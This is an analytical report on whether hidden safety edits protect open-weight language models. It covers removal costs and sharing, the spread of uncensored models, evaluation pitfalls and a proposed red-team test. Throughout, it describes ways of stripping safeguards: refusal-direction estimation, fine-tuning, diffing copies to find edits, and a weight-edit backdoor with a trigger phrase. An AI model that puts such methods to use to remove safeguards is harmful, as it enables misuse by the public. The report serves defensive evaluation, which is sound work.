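Most of the costs given so far are the time or money one attacker spends to remove one safeguard, such as two minutes for each round against the decoys or less than $100 to restore filtered biology knowledge. How much these costs protect a model depends on how many attackers have to bear them. A cost is lasting if every attacker has to bear it for each model. If one person can do the work once and everyone else can copy the result, the safeguard only causes a delay.

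### One removal, many users

Let F be the cost of the first removal, N the number of people who use the result, and c the cost of copying it. The average cost per person is

F/N + c.

Copying a modified model means downloading a file, so c is small. Suppose removing a safeguard costs $20, and hiding the safety edit raises this to $20,000. The table leaves out c, which is the same in both cases.

| People who share the result | Cost each if F is $20 | Cost each if F is $20,000 |
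|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | $20,000 |
| 100 | $0.20 | $200 |
| 10,000 | $0.002 | $2 |

Hiding the edit adds about $2 per person when 10,000 people share the result, and the full $19,980 when nobody does.

In practice, whoever removes the safeguard usually pays all of F and often gives the result away, so everyone else pays only c. The defense therefore holds only until one person is willing to spend $20,000, no matter how little the others would have paid. If 500 people could afford this and each independently has a 1% chance of spending it, the chance that at least one of them does is 99%.

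A high F is more useful for a model that few people want, because an attacker may find no modified version to download. But the models that could do the most harm probably also attract the most attention.

Repeated attacks on the decoy defense left the model worse at conversation, and anyone who downloaded the attacked version would get the worse model. This would last only until someone repaired the damage with further training and uploaded the repaired model. The false answers from Fool's Gold are a longer-lasting problem because a user has to check the answer to each new request, although people can share the answers they have checked.

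Attackers can share methods as well as models. If a removal tool costs T to build, works on M models and costs r to run on each, then F is T/M + r for each model. Publishing a tool that finds edit locations lowers F for every model with the same defense, while publishing one model's edit location helps only people who attack that model.

### When secrecy helps a defender

Peter Swire, an American law professor who had worked on privacy and computer security in the Clinton White House, tried to work out when secrecy improves security. His 2004 article *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* starts from a conflict between two slogans, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary. Computer security experts say "there is no security through obscurity", while soldiers in the Second World War learned that "loose lips sink ships".

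Swire's earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), explains the difference with a pit covered in leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but it won't catch the same person twice, or any friends that person has told where it is.

The 2004 version has five factors. The review *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) calls the model "semi-mathematical" because it ranks the factors as high or low without giving them numbers. A released model with a hidden safety edit would score roughly as follows.

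| Factor | Secrecy helps most when it is | Score for a released model |
|---|---|---|
| How well the defense stops a first attack | High | High against some standard tools, low against fine-tuning |
| Number of attacks | Low | Very high |
| What attackers learn from each attack | Low | High for refusals, lower for false answers |
| Communication among attackers | Low | Very high |
| Defender's ability to alter the defense | High | None for copies already downloaded |

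The number of attacks matters because attackers lose nothing when they fail. Swire imagines a program with twelve routes to its protected code, eleven of them booby-trapped to freeze the program permanently. An attacker with a single copy has an eleven-in-twelve chance of losing it on the first try, but one who can make more copies can try all twelve routes. Anyone who downloads a model can also keep trying, because they can reload the original file if they damage it.

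Swire contrasts what attackers learn from a pit with what they learn from a hidden camera. Falling into a pit reveals where it is, but a burglar can pass a camera many times without learning that it exists. Hidden safety edits are more like pits because the attacker can measure whether each change to the model made refusals less likely. Fool's Gold is closer to the camera because a false answer looks like a successful attack.

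Swire's example of communication is video games, where websites with secrets and walkthroughs appear almost as soon as a game is released. A defender can counter this by filling in old pits and digging new ones between attacks, which makes each attack a first attack again. This option isn't available to a developer once the model file is on someone else's computer.

Replying to critics on a security mailing list, Swire (2004) described the project as an attempt to find out how far Kerckhoffs's assumption generalizes, and argued that "no security through obscurity" is often wrong outside cryptography. Closed models fit this argument well because their developers keep control that they would give up by releasing the weights, so the same secret protects an open-weight model much less.

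### How far removals spread

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) is an early large-scale count of modified models. It covers 8,608 repositories that 1,303 accounts had posted by September 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Sokhansanj found them by searching for words such as "uncensored" and included ambiguous cases, so some may still have their safeguards. Many others are repackaged copies of the same model.

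To check whether the modifications worked, Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones. Only about 3% of the modified models' responses were errors or nonsense, so people who downloaded these models mostly got working ones.

The repositories had 43.1 million recorded downloads, or about 5,500 for each one with available data. If 5,500 people split the cost of a $20,000 removal, each would pay about $3.60. The average is only a rough guide to N, because one person can download a model several times and a few repositories account for most of the downloads. The top 20 accounts served 85.8% of all downloads.

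Cybersecurity Wiki's summary of Swire treats repeated, low-cost attacks as the main reason secrecy fails, but the copying of open-weight models with their safeguards removed may matter even more. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 compressed versions, repackaged to run on ordinary computers, from January 2024 to early March 2026. That is 2.4 copies per original, in addition to downloads of the originals. A language model classified the repositories and nobody checked its accuracy, so these counts are approximate too.

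Mostly different people remove safeguards and distribute the results. Only 24% of the accounts that posted original modified models also repackaged them. Others made about 1,800 compressed versions of one account's 192 originals. Deleting an original therefore does little to stop its spread. Hugging Face no longer hosts an account that had posted 936 compressed versions, but 10a Labs reports that copies persist elsewhere.

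Evidence also suggests that shared tools reduce F. Until late 2025, removing refusals required some knowledge of how language models work internally. A new tool then let people do it with one command, and the number of new originals rose from about 89 to about 338 a month.

However, the number of applications built on modified models started to rise months before that tool appeared, as a service that makes models easy to install improved. Timing alone is weak evidence, but it suggests that use depends more on how easy a modified model is to copy and run than on how hard it was to make. In that case, raising F would affect most users only if it prevented the removal altogether.

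This sharing happens in the open. In April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of modified models, and one member said the software was on a kind of black market. But WYSU (2026) pointed out that people can download both the models and the tools from Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, which are both public.

Websites could try to reduce N by finding modified models and taking them down. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) describes a detector that combines signs from a model's weights and activations. It scored 0.95 at recognizing models with their refusals removed, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed versions that 10a Labs found, so a website could start with those accounts. People could still move to other sites or exchange files privately, so takedowns would make copying less convenient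 but not expensive.

### What a delay is worth

Safeguards on open-weight models currently cause hardly any delay. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* reports that modified versions appear within days of major releases. Those releases had ordinary safeguards, so this doesn't show how long a hidden edit would last, but it does give a baseline for comparison. A hidden edit that lasted six weeks would add nearly six weeks of delay.

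Delay is most valuable when people use the time to make the harm less likely. Suppose a model can help criminals exploit a software flaw, and owners are fixing half of the remaining vulnerable machines each month. After a three-month delay, only an eighth of the machines are still vulnerable. If nobody is fixing them, the criminals find just as many targets three months later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the wide spread of open-weight models inevitable and recommends building resilience to their risks. A delay gives people more time to build that resilience, but it only helps if they know they need to.

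The delay also stops mattering once attackers can get an equally capable model with a weaker safeguard. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

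If those gaps stay the same, an American open-weight model will match today's Kimi in about three months. A hidden edit in Kimi would then delay attackers by at most three months, and less if another Chinese developer caught up sooner. The same edit in Ergo would cause almost no delay, since attackers could use the more capable Kimi instead. This assumes that the rival model's safeguards are easy to remove, which TamperBench's results make likely. If every leading developer hid its edits, attackers would use whichever comparable model had its safeguards removed first.

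These estimates come from general benchmarks, and dangerous abilities may spread at a different rate. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found a longer gap for cybersecurity. During that time, defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before an open-weight model can exploit them. A hidden edit that added two months would extend a six-month head start to eight, which could help someone responsible for updating hospital computers.

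The strongest reason to distrust a delay is that it may lead developers to release models they would otherwise have held back. Suppose a developer would have waited a year to publish a dangerous model, but publishes it now because it has a hidden edit that lasts one month. The public loses eleven months of protection, and the developer can't recall the model. A delay is a clear gain only if the developer would have released the model at the same time anyway.

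### A new key for each release or recipient

A developer can't move the edit in a model that people have already downloaded, but can choose a new random location for the next release. The decoy directions that Muhamed and colleagues use start from random values, and each training run takes about two minutes, so making new decoys for every release would take little time.

If each release uses a new key, finding the edit in one model doesn't reveal where it is in the next. Suppose ten releases have 10,000 users each, and finding the edit costs $20,000. If all ten use the same location, attackers pay once, or $0.20 per user. If each has its own, they pay ten times, or $2 per user. Separate keys make the attack ten times as expensive, but the cost per user is still small.

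New keys also help only if finding the location is the hard part of the attack. Repeatedly estimating the refusal direction works the same way whichever random decoys the developer planted. Once someone has automated that attack, a new key only means running the tool again.

A developer could also put the edit in a different place in each recipient's copy. Shared instructions such as "change these ten neurons" would then fail on other copies. But people could still share a modified model, which would work for everyone, so N and the average cost would stay the same.

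Giving out different copies can even make the edit easier to find. Suppose the copies are identical except for ten edited neurons, chosen at random for each recipient from the 458,752 in Llama 3.1 8B. Each choice is a 166-bit secret, but any two copies will differ in only about 20 neurons. With three copies, almost every neuron will be unedited in at least two of them, so comparing them reveals the unedited checkpoint.

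The developer could also put each copy in different coordinates to make direct comparison harder. But Zhang and Goldstein were able to align the coordinates of models that had been trained quite differently, and copies of one model should be easier to align. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem with disguised weights on phones and laptops, where each new key gave attackers another view of the same model.

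Separate copies are more useful for tracing leaks. If somebody uploads a modified model, a hidden mark might show whose copy it came from. Anyone who shares one would then face a lasting risk of being identified. For this to work, recipients must prove who they are, and the mark must survive further training, which weakened all the watermarks tested in *OpenStamp*. Everyone must also get the model from the developer, but Sokhansanj notes that other people's uploads don't necessarily require the login that the original does.

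Tracing might work for a model that goes to a few hundred vetted laboratories. Requiring registration for a model that anybody can download would remove much of the reason for releasing the weights, and researchers would no longer all be studying the same model.

### When AI does the searching

Estimates of F often assume that a skilled person has to do the work. At $100 an hour, 200 hours of expert analysis costs $20,000. If an AI system can do the same analysis for $20, F falls to $20 without any change to the released model.

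AI systems have recently become much better at this kind of analysis. In 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read and write the weights of small neural networks directly. *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) describes one of their results, in which Astra edited 0.016% of the weights in a language model with 0.8 billion parameters and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

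*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, by a team at the Alan Turing Institute, repeated several of the experiments and traced how quickly the ability appeared. The team showed models the weights of small networks and asked what each network did. In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 mostly guessed, giving the same answer for 19 of 20 game-playing networks. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 identified 28 of 29 networks correctly.

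The team also asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to translate a network that plays the game Breakout into ordinary computer code. The models had the weights and the game's rules but couldn't run the network. They finished in about four and six minutes, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested.

That network was unusually easy to read because Astra had written it, using only 815 nonzero weights out of 20,486. Ordinary training leaves nearly every weight in use. When the team trained networks on three new games, Astra figured out where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked. Astra could often tell that a small language model had been poisoned, but it never found the trigger or described the bad behavior. These results don't show that an AI system can find a hidden safety edit in a model with 8 billion parameters by reading the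 weights.

It is also unclear whether Astra's edits show understanding. The Turing team notes that the mathematics score rose because the edited model stopped repeating itself, and that the language-model experiments let Astra use code. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit which raises a benchmark score may come from search rather than understanding. The distinction matters a lot to people who want to understand neural networks, but much less to an attacker, who only needs the search to succeed and can leave an AI agent running overnight.

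A developer might hide a safety edit inside a useful change, so that comparing checkpoints would reveal the altered weights but not which part of the change was for safety. Mendoza-Smith combined two changes in a similar way, adjusting the same weights that Astra had edited so that the model also produced a marker phrase in response to a trigger. The marker appeared on 94.7% of prompts with the trigger and on none of 283 without it, and the model kept its improvement in mathematics. Each repetition cost about $9. However, Mendoza-Smith found the values with ordinary training, and an attacker can use ordinary training to change them again.

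Companies that run closed models can refuse to help with an attack or watch for people attempting one. Attackers can avoid this by using open-weight models, which are quickly getting better at reading weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro named the right game in 11 of 12 attempts, compared with 6 of 12 for the previous generation. It is still far behind Astra at writing weights. Its Breakout networks scored between 19 and 68, while Astra's averaged 457.

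A developer can estimate F more reliably by counting the computation an attack needs instead of the hours an expert would take. A 166-bit secret that leaves no trace in the weights and must be guessed all at once is as hard for a clever attacker to guess as for anyone else. But if the attacker can test each neuron separately, an AI agent can run all the tests without an expert.

Nobody can calculate in advance how much work it will take to discover a shortcut, such as a statistical trace that the designer overlooked. This is also the part of an attacker's work that AI systems are most likely to reduce. A developer can have the best current models look for shortcuts before release, but the released weights will also have to withstand searches by later models.

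## Which attackers a hidden edit can stop, and how to test the claim

A hidden edit can stop one attacker completely and barely slow another, so a developer who says it protects a model has to say which attackers it protects the model from. Choi distinguishes three kinds of attacker by how much they know about the defense. People who download somebody else's modified model and people with inside information also matter in practice.

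### Five attackers

| Attacker | What they have | What stands in their way |
|---|---|---|
| Tool user | The released weights and standard tools | The tools look in the wrong place |
| Informed attacker | The same, plus the published method | Extra training, larger changes or repeated attempts |
| Key hunter | The same, plus expertise and perhaps a related model | The randomness of the key |
| Downloader | Another person's modified model | Nothing, once somebody has shared one |
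| Insider | The key or the unedited checkpoint | Whatever the safeguard withstands without secrecy |

The tool user doesn't know that the developer hid anything, and runs existing fine-tuning, editing or merging software on the published weights. Hidden edits work best against this attacker. For example, the decoy directions cut the standard attack's success rate to 1.8%. But once someone updates a popular tool to account for the defense, the tool's users can get past the defense without knowing it exists.

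The informed attacker knows how the defense works and which keys are possible, but not which key the developer chose. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, this is the weakest attacker worth designing for. Choi expects this attacker to respond with larger changes, more data and more training, all of which cost money but require no special insight.

The key hunter tries to recover the key or work around it, for example by aligning the released weights with those of a related public model. Success probably depends more on whether such a model exists than on the attacker's skill.

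The downloader needs less skill than anyone else in the table but gets the same model as the most capable attacker who shares one.

Insiders include employees, contractors and anyone else who can read the training logs. Suppose 20 people could leak the key, on purpose or by accident, and each has a 1% chance of doing so in any year. The chance that it leaks within three years is 45%. The developer can reduce this risk by destroying the key, because nobody needs it to run the model. Destroying the key doesn't suit secret coordinates, though, because Choi designed them so that authorized people could keep editing the model easily. The unedited checkpoint could also still leak, and most developers would want to keep it for training later versions.

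### What the existing defenses assume

Each of the three main defenses that rely on hiding or deception excludes some of these attackers, or some of the methods they could use.

| | Secret coordinates | Decoy directions | Fool's Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the attacker know the method? | Depends on the attacker | Yes | Yes |
| Can the attacker get the unedited checkpoint? | The key hunter may have it or a related model | No | No, because this is the model's first release |
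| Does the defense cover fine-tuning? | Only restricted kinds | No | Only if the attacker has no independent source of correct answers |
| Does it cover prompt attacks? | No | Not in the main threat model | No |

These are reasonable ways to limit a research project. Whether they are reasonable for a released model depends on who wants to attack it.

Muhamed and colleagues exclude fine-tuning because most people who remove refusals use public tools that need no training. That describes the typical attacker fairly well, but a determined attacker can fine-tune a model of this size cheaply. The paper doesn't report what happens to the decoys under fine-tuning, and nothing in the design resists it, so a developer should assume that the decoys give no protection against it. Choi's exclusions are just as serious, because they include low-rank adaptation at a high enough rank.

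Only the company that trained the model can realistically assume that the unedited checkpoint is private. Yet Muhamed and colleagues suggest that hosting platforms and distributors could also add decoys to models before passing them on. If a platform did this to a model that was already public, attackers could use the original instead. They could also compare the two versions to look for the edits. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) also says that low-rank edits could remain visible to someone with reference weights.

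The experiments didn't meet this condition. Both decoy studies used language models whose originals anyone can download, and Russinovich describes these models as stand-ins for an unreleased one. This is a sensible way to measure the effect, but no developer has yet tried either defense on a model whose original was private.

Fool's Gold also assumes that the attacker has no other source of correct information. Russinovich considers three kinds of attacker: those who can't check any of the model's answers, those who can check a proposed value but not supply a missing one, and those who can get new values from elsewhere. On Qwen3-14B, an attacker who combined 64 answers per request and couldn't check anything accepted a fully correct procedure for about 4% of requests. The rate rose to 16% when the attacker could check half the critical values.

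An outside source of answers helps more. Russinovich fine-tuned the altered Qwen3-14B on unverified answers to 100 prompts from a publicly available modified model of a different family. This raised the share of critical values that Qwen3-14B stated correctly from 16% to 38%. An undefended model given the same training also ended at 38%, so on this measure the defense no longer made a difference. Both did worse than the undefended model without this training, which got about 53% right. Training on false versions of the answers, rewritten by the same outside model, repaired nothing, so the repair came from the information in the answers rather than from fine-tuning itself.

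The outside source in that experiment was a free download, so the assumption looks weak for most models. It is more realistic for a model containing knowledge that no other available model has. The protection also matters most for such a model, but it lasts only until another developer releases a model with the same knowledge.

### How small changes overturned claims of durability

Even a developer who states the assumptions clearly can overestimate a defense by testing it badly. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reexamined two defenses against fine-tuning. One was TAR, an early attempt by Tamirisa and colleagues to train a model to resist further training. The other was Representation Noising, which tries to turn a model's activations on harmful material into random noise. Its developers had reported that a model treated this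 way still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples.

Qi and colleagues reran the original attack on Representation Noising five times with the same model, code and settings. They changed only the order of the training examples, which the original code had kept fixed. At two of the three training speeds, the most harmful of the five runs was about as harmful as the same attack on an undefended model.

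They did the same with three attacks on TAR, using a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing scores 25%. The original paper reported that two of the attacks failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45%. When each attack was run five times, all three raised the score to more than 60% at least once, close to the model's score before TAR. The published figures were within the range of the new results, so they weren't false, but the original researchers had run each attack too few times to see how well it could do.

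Other small changes also mattered:

- **Software.** Attacks with a widely used training library were generally more reliable than attacks with the researchers' own code.
- **Training schedule.** TAR made the first few training steps unstable, which often wrecked the attacker's model. A gentler start avoided this, and the attack then succeeded consistently.
- **Prompt format.** An early version of TAR scored near chance in the test's standard format. It scored above 45% when the questions came in the model's normal chat format and graders read its full answers.
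- **Unrelated data.** Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the behavior that Representation Noising was meant to remove.

The last two results suggest that the models still contained the information and had only stopped producing it under the original test conditions. Qi and colleagues therefore warn against saying that a model has "unlearned" something just because it scores badly on one test.

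They also object to averaging over attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues reported TAR's average result against 28 attacks, but 20 of these were variations of fine-tuning on the same dataset. Only two used low-rank adaptation, and those two largely broke the defense. For example, suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two raise it to 60%. The average is 27.5%, which makes the defense look almost completely successful, although any attacker can choose one of the two attacks that work.

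Later researchers have adopted much of this advice. Russinovich calculated new attacks for each defended model and checked that they worked before evaluating the defense. If an attack failed to remove the refusals, Russinovich searched for a stronger one instead of crediting the defense. Hossain and colleagues built a shared set of attacks and measurements because papers on tamper resistance had used such different ones that nobody could compare their results. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines what remains of these defenses after researchers correct the problems that Qi and colleagues found. It tests six defenses instead of two and concludes that they erode as training continues.

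The decoy directions show that the problem remains. Muhamed and colleagues report 65% for repeated re-estimation, but only for one version of the defense. A second version, with separately tuned settings, reached 75%, slightly worse than the undefended model's 73%.

### Measuring what the secret adds

None of these studies shows how much protection comes from the secret itself. Choi's ratio of an attacker's effort without the key to the effort with it comes closest, but so far it covers only simplified linear models. The following test is this report's own proposal.

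The developer prepares several models with the hidden edit, each with a new random key, and recruits teams of attackers with similar skills. Every team gets the released weights, a full description of the method and the same budget. Half the teams, chosen at random, also get the edit location. Teams may use any attack, including those that ignore the location. The developer then finds the successful removal that used the least of the budget in each group, and the difference between the two measures how much harder secrecy makes removal.

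In symbols, let K be the cost of removing the safeguard by using a known location, S the cost if the attacker has to find the location first, and B the cost of the cheapest attack that ignores it. The value of the secret is

min(S, B) − min(K, B).

This can never be more than B, however long the key is. The table gives invented results for three different edits.

| Edit | Cheapest removal, location disclosed | Cheapest removal, location withheld | What secrecy buys | Ratio |
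|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $40 | $35 | 8 |
| B | $3,000 | $3,200 | $200 | 1.07 |
| C | $5 | $9,000 | $8,995 | 1,800 |

Edit A has a better ratio than edit B, but removing B costs 80 times as much as removing A when the location is secret and 600 times as much when it isn't. The developer of edit B could publish the location and lose very little protection. Edit C looks strongest while its location is secret, but removing it costs only $5 once the location leaks. A developer should therefore report the cost of removal both with and without the location, not just the ratio or the difference.

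Muhamed and colleagues have in effect run part of such a test. They argue that decoy neurons are hard to find because the attacker doesn't know which layers contain them, but their paper lists the layers for seven models. When they tried to switch off the decoys on Llama-3, they searched only the right layers, and attack success rose to at most 17%. This suggests that keeping the layers secret adds little. They didn't measure attack success when the attacker knows the exact neurons. If it then returned to about the undefended level, nearly all the protection would come from the attacker not knowing which neurons are decoys.

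For attacks that use only fine-tuning, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) measures the attacker's effort more exactly. It counts the training steps until the model's average error on the attacker's data falls to a chosen level, and treats the count as infinite if the error never falls that far. The count applies only to a stated attack, which specifies the weights the attacker trains and how fast. Comparing fine-tuning with other attacks requires a common unit, such as money or hours of computing.

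The developer also has to decide in advance what counts as a successful attack, because an attack that ruins the model is of little use. Muhamed and colleagues propose counting only attacks that keep the model's quality above some minimum. The table shows how the choice of minimum affects their results. It gives the highest attack success over eight rounds of re-estimation, counting only rounds after which the model's conversational quality scored at least the stated minimum out of ten.

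| Lowest acceptable quality | No defense | Decoys | RepBend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73% | 65% | 58% |
| 7 | 73% | 28% | 43% |

RepBend, which uses training, does better if attackers will accept a score of 6, and the decoys do better if they insist on 7. A developer who chose the minimum acceptable score after seeing the results could make either defense look better.

The cheapest success in each group matters more than the average, because one person can share the result with everyone. Suppose five teams attack edit C without knowing its location. Three succeed, at costs of $9,000, $11,000 and $14,000, and two give up after spending $20,000. The figure to report is $9,000, though this probably overestimates the cost of the cheapest real attack, because far more than five teams would attack a popular model.

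Two additions would make the test more informative. First, the developer could give the successful team's notes to a new team, along with a model that has a different key. If the new team needs only $30, then the $9,000 went mostly to working out a method, and new keys will do little to protect later releases. Second, another team could attack a model with the best edit the developer can make without hiding anything. If removing that edit costs $10,000, the developer has accepted a weaker safeguard in order to hide it.

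### What a developer can fairly claim

Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models don't give results of tampering tests, so even a narrow claim based on a proper test would be an improvement. Qi and colleagues suggest burglary ratings for safes as an example. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies the attacker, the tools and the time, and nobody takes it to mean the safe can't be opened. A rating for a model would describe only the first successful attack, because once it succeeds, other people can copy the result.

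After a test with the results invented for edit C, a developer could fairly say:

- Teams that knew the method but not the location spent at least $9,000 to remove the safeguard.
- Teams that knew the location needed only $5, so the protection depends almost entirely on the secret.
- Each team could spend up to $20,000 and use fine-tuning, weight edits, prompts and changes to activations.
- An attack counted as successful if the model answered at least 80% of the harmful test requests and kept at least 90% of its score on ordinary tasks.
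- The unedited checkpoint was private during the test, and the results don't apply if it becomes public.

Other statements about the same results would go too far.

| Overstated claim | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "The safeguard can't be removed" | Three teams removed it |
| "Misusing this model costs $9,000" | Only the first attacker has to pay that, and everyone else can download the result |
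| "A 166-bit key protects the safeguard" | The length of the key says nothing about attacks that don't need it |
| "The model resists tampering" | This doesn't say which kinds of tampering, or how much of it |
| "The model has unlearned the dangerous material" | A low test score may mean only that the model doesn't show what it knows |
| "The safeguard withstood 95% of attacks" | Attackers can choose from the other 5% |

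A fair claim also needs a date and a list of the AI systems the teams used. If the same search costs $500 with next year's models, the developer can repeat the test and publish the lower figure.
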